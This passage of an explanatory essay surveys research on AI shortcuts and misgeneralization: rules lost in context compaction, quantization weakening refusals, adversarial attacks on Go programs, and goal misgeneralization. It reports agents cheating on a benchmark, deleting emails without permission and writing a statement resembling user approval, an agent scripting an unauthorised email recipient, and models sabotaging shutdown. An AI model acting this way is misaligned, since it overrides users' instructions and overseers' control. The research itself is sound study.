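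In ProgramBench, one of the benchmarks, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. Three rules forbid the agent to copy the original, use the internet or submit work that isn't its own. The researchers prompted the model to keep such constraints in its summary, but the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules. By the tenth compaction, the average had risen to 1.93. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules on average, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

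The scores can stay high because most of what the agent needs is in its files. If a summary leaves out how far the work has progressed, the agent can reread its code. The goal also stays the same, and no user adds instructions along the way. But the rules appear only in the first message, and the score depends on how many tests the finished program passes. If a summary left out all three rules, the agent could download the original from the internet and still get an excellent score.

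Some agents cheated on ProgramBench. Salle and colleagues found that the cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules can't have started it. They suggest that cheating may instead contribute to the loss, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it in a summary.

They also identified 269 instructions in 44 coding sessions between real users and agents. Compaction dropped 6.2 percent of the instructions that described a feature to build, but 35.9 percent of those about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. An agent is least likely to be able to recover the last two kinds by looking at its own code.

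Overall, 81 percent of the instructions in these sessions survived, compared with 17 percent in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. They added an instruction to the start of a conversation that had taken place without it, so nothing later referred back to it. In the real sessions, the largest group of instructions described the software itself. The models were also different. The higher figure is probably the better guide for someone using a coding agent, but losing more than a third of the "don't touch this" instructions is still a serious problem.

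### How much loss is unavoidable

Tirmazi and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable in compaction, which they treat as a communication problem. Alice, the summariser, has the full history and sends one message to Bob, the model that later reads the summary. Bob then receives a question and has to answer it using only that message. The smallest summary that can answer a given set of questions is exactly as long as the shortest message that would let Bob answer them, and computer scientists have already worked out that length for many kinds of question.

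Suppose an agent has listed the *N* outside packages that a program uses, and the user may later ask whether any of them appears on a list of insecure packages. That list could name any single package, so the summary has to allow a correct answer about every package that could exist. Two different sets of packages can therefore never share a summary. If each package's name takes *m* bits, the number of bits required is at least

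$$\log_2\binom{2^m}{N}\;\ge\;N\,(m-\log_2 N)$$

For 1,000 packages with 64-bit names, this comes to about 54,000 bits, compared with 64,000 for the uncompressed list. Because the agent has to write the summary before it knows the question, no summariser can do much better than keeping the list, however capable the model behind it.

The theorem gives the minimum a summary must contain, but real summarisers can do much worse than the best possible summary of the same length. The same researchers gave Anthropic's compaction service a set of 15,000 items and told it that every later question would ask whether some item was in the set. The answers were little better than random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for storing an approximate record of a set, made far fewer errors at the same size.

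The theorem also does not justify losing a short rule. Summaries in Wang and colleagues' experiments averaged about 350 to 860 tokens, so a 47-token rule would have fitted. Unlike with a list of packages, the user has said in advance that a standing instruction will matter later.

### When a summary changes the goal

In one of the simulated inbox sessions, the summary left out the rule and also changed the task. The user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user said to continue, the agent deleted ten of them. If the summary had dropped only the words "don't act", the agent's job would still have been to make suggestions.

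This case blurs the distinction between shortcuts and wrong goals. The pavement robot's shortcut left its cost function unchanged but spoiled the calculation that used it, whereas here the shortcut replaced the goal. After compaction, the agent may have planned well for the task in its summary, and more computing power might only have helped it find more emails to delete. Someone who examined it at that point would conclude that it had a misspecified objective.

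Given the whole record, this is better described as a shortcut failure, because the user's request was correct and the agent had received it. The diagnosis affects the repair, since rewording an already clear request would do little good if the next summary could change it again.

The altered goal may also explain why repeating the rule didn't stop every deletion, since a rule against acting without permission conflicts with a summary that describes deletion as the task. In one of the 13 sessions where the agent still deleted emails, it wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool. Chen's pinned rules worked every time in the main experiment, but there the agent had to make only one decision after compaction, whereas in the inbox it kept working for many steps.

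If this explanation is right, agent programs should preserve the user's original request word for word, as well as the standing instructions. The separate list that Wang and colleagues designed wouldn't preserve the full request, because it deliberately leaves out instructions that apply only to the current task, such as "Suggest what you would delete."

Chen's results may show the same effect. DeepSeek-V4 broke rules in 59 percent of episodes after compaction, but performed the same actions in only 37 percent when it had never had a rule. Chen attributes the gap to the summary, which makes the pending request look normal and omits the reason to refuse it. The gap could also be due to chance, since each group had only 27 episodes.

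An agent can also lose its goal when its context is cleared rather than summarised. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, quotes an October 2026 report by OpenAI about one of its agents. After a reset cleared its context partway through a task, the agent took up an unrelated, malicious task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an outgoing email. It never ran them. Lost memory could explain why the agent abandoned the original task, but not why it chose the malicious one. Zava recommends that after any reset or compaction, the agent program reload the task and its permissions before allowing the agent to use a tool.

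### Discarding part of the cache

Software can also shorten a model's memory without changing the text of the conversation. For each token, every layer of the model computes a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. When the model produces the next token, it compares a query with all the stored keys to decide how much weight each earlier token should get, then combines the values using those weights:

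$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of each key. The softmax function turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. The model stores its keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and some software saves memory by discarding the entries that seem least useful. An instruction can then remain on the user's screen even though the model can no longer use most of it.

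In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025), Chen, Geh and colleagues tested five ways of choosing which cache entries to discard. They used two models and 541 prompts with instructions a program could check, such as which language to answer in. As they discarded more of the cache, the models continued to follow some instructions but effectively ignored others. With one method, a model almost always answered in the right language at first, but quickly got worse at this when the prompt contained several instructions.

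Some instructions are harder than others to follow from partial information. But performance also became uneven sooner in prompts with several instructions than in prompts with one, and the researchers found that the methods often discard much more of one instruction than of another. For example, if a prompt has two 50-token instructions and the software keeps only the latest 50 tokens, it keeps all of the second instruction and none of the first. A fairer rule would keep 25 tokens of each.

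The researchers modified existing methods along these lines, and the models followed multiple instructions better at the same level of compression. But equal shares weren't enough by themselves. One of the five original methods already discarded entries quite evenly but performed badly because it often discarded the wrong ones.

An average score can hide this kind of failure. If a prompt contains ten instructions and compression makes the model ignore one, the model still follows 90 percent of its instructions. That may be acceptable if the lost instruction was about formatting, but not if it required the agent to ask before deleting anything.

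### Rounding a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers that it learned in training. Developers usually store each one in 16 bits, and quantization rounds them to fewer. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits and 3.5 at 4 bits, which can be the difference between needing a data centre and running on a laptop. A simple version of the rounding is

$$Q(x)=s\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{x-z}{s}\right)+z$$

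where *s* is the gap between neighbouring allowed values and *z* shifts the whole scale. With *s* = 0.1 and *z* = 0, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Four bits allow only 16 different values.

The Army could have worked out how far the Patriot's range gate would drift each hour, but nobody can trace the effect of billions of rounded weights in that way. Developers instead try to keep the rounded model's outputs close to the original's on a sample of text. If *W* is a layer's weights and *X* is its input, they try to minimise

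$$\|WX-Q(W)Q(X)\|^2$$

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* that this target is incomplete because it measures how far the outputs have moved, but not whether the model still behaves safely. Safety training may change only a small share of the model's predictions, so a method can closely match the original model on ordinary text while undoing some of those changes.

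They tested this on several models, and the table gives the results for LLaMA3.1-8B. OSTQuant is an existing rounding method, and CAQ is their own. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Both accuracy columns are percentages.

| Version | Perplexity | Accuracy on general tasks | Accuracy on safety questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, 16-bit | 6.14 | 67.24 | 50.3 |
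| After fine-tuning, 16-bit | 7.23 | 68.03 | 62.6 |
| OSTQuant, 4-bit | 8.29 | 65.32 | 57.5 |
| CAQ, 4-bit | 8.41 | 65.54 | 60.1 |

OSTQuant reduced the model's general accuracy by 2.7 points and its safety accuracy by 5.1 points, about two-fifths of what fine-tuning had added. CAQ adjusts the model before rounding to keep its predictions close to the fine-tuned version's and away from those of the earlier, less safe version. It recovered about half of the loss on this model and nearly three-quarters on LLaMA2-7B, but only a tenth on Qwen2-7B.

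Compression can cause larger losses in a model's refusal of harmful requests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Q-resafe*, 2025) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with harmful requests 0.3 percent of the time, while a 4-bit version did so 16.9 percent of the time. The method used to make the 4-bit version retrains the model on harmless examples while rounding its weights. The 4-bit version scored slightly higher than the original on one test of conversation quality (6.71, up from 6.65) but lower on another (66.54, down from 71.37).

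Rounding may not be the only cause of that. The researchers note that even slight retraining can weaken a model's safety, and the 8-bit version, which loses much less precision, still complied 15.1 percent of the time. They also tested AWQ, a method that rounds without retraining. Different sampling settings alone raised the original model's rate to 29.8 percent, and under those settings the 4-bit AWQ version complied 42.4 percent of the time. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of rounding, and the increase is still substantial. The researchers propose repairing the rounded model by retraining only the weights that matter most for safety, using the original model's answers.

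Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether a developer could skip safety tests when a rounded model still writes well. In nine of the 51 combinations of model and number format studied, text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Those nine included seven of the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, another common rounding method.

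The number of bits alone doesn't determine how much compression changes a model's refusal rate. One 4-bit format never changed the rate by more than 3 points, according to the AI model that judged the answers, while GPTQ, also at 4 bits, changed it by as much as 51. Probes of the models' internal workings couldn't reliably identify the dangerous versions. The largest models in the study had about 7 billion weights, so much larger ones may respond differently to compression.

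Rounding a model's weights raises the same difficulty as the rewritten summary. A classical planner stores its costs separately from the procedure that uses them, but the same weights hold a language model's knowledge, skills and tendency to refuse. Rounding them to save memory can therefore change what the model refuses to do. In the worst case Kadadekar found, a small Llama model's refusals fell by 68 points while its text-quality score rose by 8, so the rounded model would have looked like an improvement on a check of text quality alone.

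## Learned cues that stand in for reasoning

Developers know they are taking a shortcut when they compact a conversation or round a model's weights, but training can also give a model a shortcut that nobody chose. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on a set of examples. If a simple cue predicts the right answer in nearly all of them, a model that relies on the cue makes few errors, so further training does little to replace the cue with the reasoning it stands in for.

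Researchers call this shortcut learning, the subject of a 2020 article by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Half of the images come from a portable machine used at the bedsides of very ill patients, 80 percent of whom have pneumonia. The other half come from a fixed machine, and only 10 percent of those patients have it. A model that ignored the lungs and diagnosed pneumonia whenever an image came from the portable machine would be right 85 percent of the time. At a clinic that uses only portable machines and where 10 percent of patients have pneumonia, the same model would diagnose it in everyone and be right 10 percent of the time. Testing the model on more images from the first hospital wouldn't reveal the problem, because the type of machine does predict pneumonia there.

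Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, discuss the same problem in agents that learn by trial and error. They expect such an agent to learn a stand-in for its intended objective when the stand-in is easier to learn, either because it uses simpler features or because it gives more frequent feedback.

The pavement robot's engineers could set its planner to consider slides again. A learned cue has no such setting, and the model's owners may not know the cue exists until it fails.

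### The car-wash question

In February 2026 someone asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a follow-up test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly every time. The models apparently relied on distance, which is a good cue for most short trips but irrelevant to this one.

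The models' mistake doesn't seem to come from missing information. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-metre version of the question twenty times, and it recommended walking every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 cases. That follow-up question is a strong hint, but the model could hardly have used it without knowing that a car wash needs a car.

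Jo also tried changing the instructions. Telling the model that the car was parked in the driveway, along with other facts about the user, produced 6 correct answers out of 20. Telling it to write down the situation and the task before making a recommendation produced 17, even though this added no facts. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three failures. This was a small study of one model and one question, but it suggests that the model had the relevant knowledge and often didn't use it.

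Li and colleagues looked more closely at how the cue and the hidden requirement combine. They took seven models that anyone can download and varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At each distance they measured the model's preference as

$$s=\log p(\text{walk})-\log p(\text{drive})$$

which is positive when the model favours walking. For comparison, they asked the same models about going to a coffee shop, where distance really should decide the matter. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, it would favour driving to the car wash at every distance.

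None of the models did this for the right reason. Each model's preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance in much the same way as its preference for walking to the coffee shop. The hidden requirement lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount, without flattening it. Four of the models show how this works:

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Average effect of the requirement | Distance at which it first favours driving to the car wash |
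|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

The requirement had by far the largest effect on Qwen3-4B, but that model's initial preference for walking was so strong that it still recommended walking. GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven to favour driving at short distances, although the requirement affected it slightly less than it affected Qwen3-32B. GPT-OSS-120B got the answer right because it hardly favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away. Anyone who tested it only on the car wash question would probably conclude that it had taken the car into account.

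A simpler rule, take-the-best, would do better here. It stops at the first useful cue, so a version that first checked whether the car has to be there would recommend driving regardless of the distance. The models in effect add the two considerations together, so a short enough distance can outweigh the need to have the car there, which should decide the answer on its own.

The researchers scored the two possible answers directly, without letting the models write out their reasoning first, which may make the cue look stronger than it is in ordinary use. But they found a similar weakness when they let 14 models answer freely. On questions where some object has to be at the destination, the models were right 61.5 percent of the time on average. On questions with other kinds of hidden requirement, such as a shop that doesn't offer the service or a method that can't do the job, average accuracy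 ranged from 82 to 93 percent. In 19 scenarios that the researchers wrote with a strong, a medium and a weak cue, accuracy rose from 70 to 76 to 84 percent as the cue weakened.

### Scoring questions in pairs

A model can also answer the car-wash question correctly through a different shortcut. If it has learned that driving is usually the safe recommendation, it will say "drive" without considering why the car is needed. To detect this, Li and colleagues also ask about a trip that doesn't require the car, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that reasons about the car should now recommend walking, while a model that always favours driving will still say "drive".

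They built 100 such pairs, in which a small edit removes the requirement and reverses the best answer. In one pair the edit changes a couch to a lamp, which a person can carry. Five people judged each version of each question, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the answer to each version. They then put the questions to ten models, seven times each, and calculated

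$$S=p_A-p_R$$

Here *p<sub>A</sub>* is how often the model chooses the cautious action, the one that satisfies the requirement, when the requirement applies, and *p<sub>R</sub>* is how often it chooses that action when the requirement has been removed. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always or never chooses the cautious action scores 0.

| | Cautious when the requirement applies | Cautious when it doesn't | S |
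|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 |

Ordinary accuracy tests use only the first column, where Claude Opus 4.6 is perfect. Its average accuracy over both versions is 90.8 percent, which puts it fourth of the ten models. In general, ordinary accuracy exceeds this average by half the difference between the model's two error rates:

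$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_R-(1-p_A)\big)$$

GPT-5.4 was needlessly cautious 30.6 percent of the time and missed requirements 8.4 percent of the time, so ordinary accuracy overstated its performance by 11.1 points. All ten models were needlessly cautious more often than they missed requirements, so an ordinary test would have overstated the performance of each. The human figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions.

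The same bias can make a remedy look better than it is. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 list the conditions for achieving the user's goal before answering. On their larger set of questions, this raised the share it answered correctly ten times out of ten from 65.8 to 74.8 percent, but on the pairs it lowered *S* by 0.04. Another instruction, to imagine that the main resource or place in the question was unavailable, lowered DeepSeek R1's *S* from 0.84 to about 0.53, because the model became cautious whether or not it needed to be. Its accuracy on questions with a real requirement barely changed, so an ordinary test would have missed the drop in *S*.

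Only one of the 12 planned comparisons showed a reliable improvement, of 0.04. The instruction in that comparison told the model to break the goal into steps or resources, similar to the one that worked so well for Jo. Jo never tested a version of the question where walking was right, so part of the improvement Jo found could be a general push towards driving.

Automated grading can introduce the bias too. When Li and colleagues gave an AI grader a description of the hidden requirement, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to questions where the requirement no longer applied. A grader that saw only the question, the correct answer and the response made no such mistakes.

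An agent that asks about everything would pass a test of whether it asks before deleting files. In experiments with pinned rules, Chen guarded against this by checking that agents still completed the requests the rules allowed.

### How newer models do

The average score now hides large differences between models. On the 16 pairs where an object has to be present, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right action every time when the requirement applied. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 96 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 47 percent and Llama 4 Scout 28 percent. Some of the success may come from training on discussions of the original question, which spread widely online. The paired score partly corrects for this, because a model that has only memorised "drive" will also say it when the requirement is absent.

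*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon. The requests include distracting numbers that could lead the model to start calculating. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined to go along with it 54.8 percent of the time, up from 44.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5 percent of the time, up from 41.2 percent for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so only 14.4 percent of the time, despite having the best paired score.

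These figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote and selected the requests to provoke failures. Every request is impossible, so the test can't show whether a model that objects more often would also object to requests that make sense. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and the rates may well have changed.

Jo found a few answers in which the model acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. In these cases the model did the reasoning that the cue stands in for, but its answer still followed the cue.

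Giving a model more time to think helps only a little. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 short questions that people find easy. Extended thinking raised the overall accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 3 points each, but lowered it on some kinds of question. GPT-5.4's accuracy on simple physics questions fell by 27 points, though each kind had only five questions, so one or two of them could account for the drop. The eight models averaged 40 percent on the questions most like the car wash question.

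### Superhuman Go programs

In the car-wash studies, a wrong answer might come from not knowing what the user wanted. Programs that play the board game Go are a clearer case, because the objective is to win and both players can see the whole board. Players take turns placing stones, and capture a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it.

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. It searches ahead from those moves, relying on the network's estimates because it can't play every possible game to the end. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. With 4,096 visits, it plays much better than the best human players.

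Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at 4,096 search visits per move, although it loses to human amateurs. The program leads KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, gradually surrounds the ring, and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often this estimate doesn't fall until one move before the capture.

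A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the program's games and used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. People can also easily learn to defend against the capture, so it isn't too complicated to foresee. KataGo was trying to win and had the rules and the full position, but it had learned a flawed way of judging positions.

KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and circular groups are rare in those games. Its developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, explains that the network has too little data to learn them well, and that what it learns from ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough. He also describes a weakness that looks even more like a learned shortcut. Go's "superko" rule forbids returning to an earlier board position. The rule almost never affects which move is best, and in some positions the network's predictions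 don't change when the rule does. An attacker can exploit this by getting KataGo to give up two stones that the rule then prevents it from winning back.

These faults do almost no harm in ordinary play because the positions that expose them hardly ever arise, but an opponent who knows about the faults can steer most games into those positions.

### Search and retraining

More search helps, but slowly, even though a program that looks far enough ahead will eventually find the capture. The attacker's win rate fell from 97 percent at 4,096 visits to 82 percent at a million and 72 percent at ten million. At ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The mistake probably persists despite so much extra computation because the network still evaluates most of the positions that the search reaches.

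In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions with circular groups. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved version, and the attacker began winning again with a slightly different circular group.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For the first defence, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new Go program using a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type of network was causing the weakness. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and one result from *Beyond the Board*, which summarises the later work.

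| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| Retrained, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Retrained, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Retrained, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Retrained, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Retrained, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
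| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

More than a year of retraining on circular groups hadn't removed the weakness. The rise from 27 to 56 percent doesn't show that retraining made KataGo worse, because the researchers trained the attackers separately, with different amounts of computation. The result for the vision transformer makes it unlikely that one type of network causes the weakness.

During the nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat each attacker more than 95 percent of the time, but then lost to the next one. Each new attack was a variation on the same ring. A person would find the variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo seems to have learned the particular shapes it trained on instead of the general idea. The defence still gave some protection. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing used to train the final version of KataGo, won 81 percent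 of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.

These 2024 results appear to be the latest published tests of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might fix it. But in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them.

### A wrong goal or a bad cue?

For some trained agents, unlike KataGo, it's hard to say whether they learned a bad cue or a wrong goal. In the best-known example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

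When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still sometimes collected the coin, mostly because the coin was in its way. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the game, reports that a similar agent got the coin in 59 percent of levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the similar agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

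Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, this agent had a reward that correctly described what its designers wanted, and it scored badly by that reward.

There is a good case that the agent learned the wrong goal. When the coin moved, the agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies with a consistent aim. The critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave much higher values to positions near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. If the agent doesn't value the coin, more time to plan would at best help it reach the wall faster.

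But the same behaviour could come from a bad cue. In every training level, moving right led to the coin, so the agent never needed to look for it. Langosco and colleagues compare this to image classifiers that rely on unreliable features. They found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

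The agent's supposed goal is also less coherent than it looks. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, instead of stopping where the critic's estimate was highest. In another game, which rewards opening chests, the agent went out of its way to collect more keys than it could use. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that show what it has already collected. This looks more like a response to the sight of a key than a plan to own as many keys as possible.

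A lack of information may explain CoinRun better than a computational shortcut does. The language models in the car-wash studies had learned that a car wash needs a car, but nothing in the CoinRun agent's training showed whether it earned points for the coin or for reaching the end, so it had no correct answer to work out. The 2023 CoinRun paper provides some support for this. In it, another agent continued learning in levels where the coin had moved, without being told when it had earned a reward, and it learned to go back for the coin.

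Both accounts predict that the original agent will run past the coin, so this behavior can't show which account is right. Both also suggest putting the coin in different places during training as a fix. The designers would first have to notice that the coin is always at the end of the level, and in a more complicated environment they might not think to check for such a pattern.

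## Telling a shortcut from a wrong goal

Watching the CoinRun agent run past more coins couldn't have settled whether it had learned a bad cue or a wrong goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the same is true of behaviour in general. Their paper is about programs that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the proof applies equally to people watching a robot.

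### What behaviour can't settle

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a planner-reward pair, written (*p*, *R*). The reward function *R* gives a number to every action in every situation. The planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, which is a choice of action for every situation. All the agent's mistakes and biases, including its computational shortcuts, belong to *p*. A pair is compatible with an observed policy *π* if

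$$p(R)=\pi$$

Their first theorem says that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs the policy. The policy therefore can't rule out any reward function, and the only planners it rules out are those that would produce it under no reward function.

Suppose the pavement robot has one choice to make, between fast and slow, and it goes fast. Three odd pairs explain this perfectly:

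| Planner | Reward for fast | Reward for slow | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes fast | 0 | 0 | The robot wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | The robot wants to go fast and makes no mistakes |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | The robot wants to go slowly and always gets it wrong |

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. The true explanation is a sensible cost function and a planner that ignores slides, but it fits the behaviour no better than the degenerate pairs do. Many programs for learning preferences treat people's choices as optimal apart from random noise. A shortcut produces the same mistake every time, so such a program would infer that the robot's cost function doesn't penalise sliding into the road.

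More observation wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows the agent's whole policy. A helper who relied on this evidence to serve the agent's wishes could do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest program that writes it out. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward gives the policy, so a program that writes out the pair needs only a little more code to write out the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair is the policy plus a line or two of code, so it is about as simple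 as a compatible pair can be.

The explanation a person would give also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For human behaviour this takes a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones, though they don't prove it. The pavement robot's real planner and cost function might be the shortest description of what it does. Even then, a degenerate pair would be about as short, because a short program could run the real planner and cost function and label the resulting behaviour as the robot's goal.

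Simplicity isn't enough to distinguish even a reward from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of *R* and have the planner reverse it back before using it, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer.

People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. When someone walks into a glass door, for example, nobody supposes that they wanted to. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. One such assumption can rule out many pairs of reward and planner at once, but anyone who rejects it can keep those pairs without contradicting the evidence.

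### What experiments add

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) separates two ways a trained system can fail in a new situation. It can lose its abilities, or it can keep them and pursue the wrong objective. Mikulik considers the second failure more dangerous, but acknowledges that there is no obvious way to measure abilities and objectives separately. A comment on the post suggests inferring a reward from the system's behaviour in the new situation, then measuring how much training a fresh system needs to do equally well by that reward. But inferring the reward requires an assumption about the planner, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is an obstacle to this proposal.

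A better reply is that we usually have evidence besides behaviour. Engineers can read a classical planner's code. They also know how they trained a model, and they can retrain it, reword its instructions or give it longer to think. This reply succeeds completely for the pavement robot, because anyone with access can inspect its cost function and its planner separately.

Experiments help less with a language model, because changing the prompt or the time limit only reveals more of the model's policy, and the theorem holds even when the whole policy is known. Someone could still claim that the model wants to obey its user when it has plenty of time and wants to disobey when it has little. Ruling this out requires an assumption, such as that a model's objective doesn't depend on how long it thinks. This assumption is mild, and experiments become informative for anyone who accepts it.

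Each test below assumes that one thing stayed the same while another changed, and the test is only as reliable as that assumption. Similar assumptions are sometimes false. For example, compaction can rewrite a model's task, and rounding a model's weights can change what it refuses to do.

### Changing the computation

One kind of test improves the agent's computation while keeping its objective and information fixed. Researchers can give the agent more thinking time, its full history instead of a summary, or its original weights instead of rounded ones, or they can repeat a rule it has already received. If the harm disappears, a shortcut probably caused it. For example, when Chen restored a rule that was missing after compaction, one model stopped breaking it.

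Repeating a rule doesn't always give such a clear answer. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials in which thirteen models faced a shutdown before finishing a simple task. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), an explicit instruction from the user to comply reduced the sabotage rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. The models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt rather than the user's message, so a tester who used only the system prompt might have wrongly concluded that clearer instructions make little difference.

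The results for GPT-5 and o3 could mean that these models were unsure which instruction took priority. They could also mean that the models resist shutdown in order to finish their work but give even more weight to explicit orders. Such models would comply with the new instruction but might resist shutdown in situations where nobody had thought to write one.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, compared the effects of more thinking and clearer instructions. They gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that were already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. The agents made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's thinking effort from lowest to highest increased its share of correct responses only from 61.5 to 65.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

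Given only the plain bug report, the same model was right 60.5 percent of the time. When Gloaguen and colleagues told it to reproduce the bug first and then either fix it or do nothing, it was right 88.5 percent of the time. When they told it only to reproduce the bug before addressing it, it was right 47.5 percent of the time. They also found that agents sometimes edited the code after realising that the bug was gone. These agents had done the relevant reasoning, so the fault looks more like a learned drive to produce a patch than a skipped calculation.

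When the bug was only partly fixed and still needed work, the successful instruction raised the share of cases in which GPT-5.4 mini did nothing from 77.3 to 93.6 percent. As with the car-wash questions, testers need cases where caution is wrong as well as cases where it is right.

### Changing the objective

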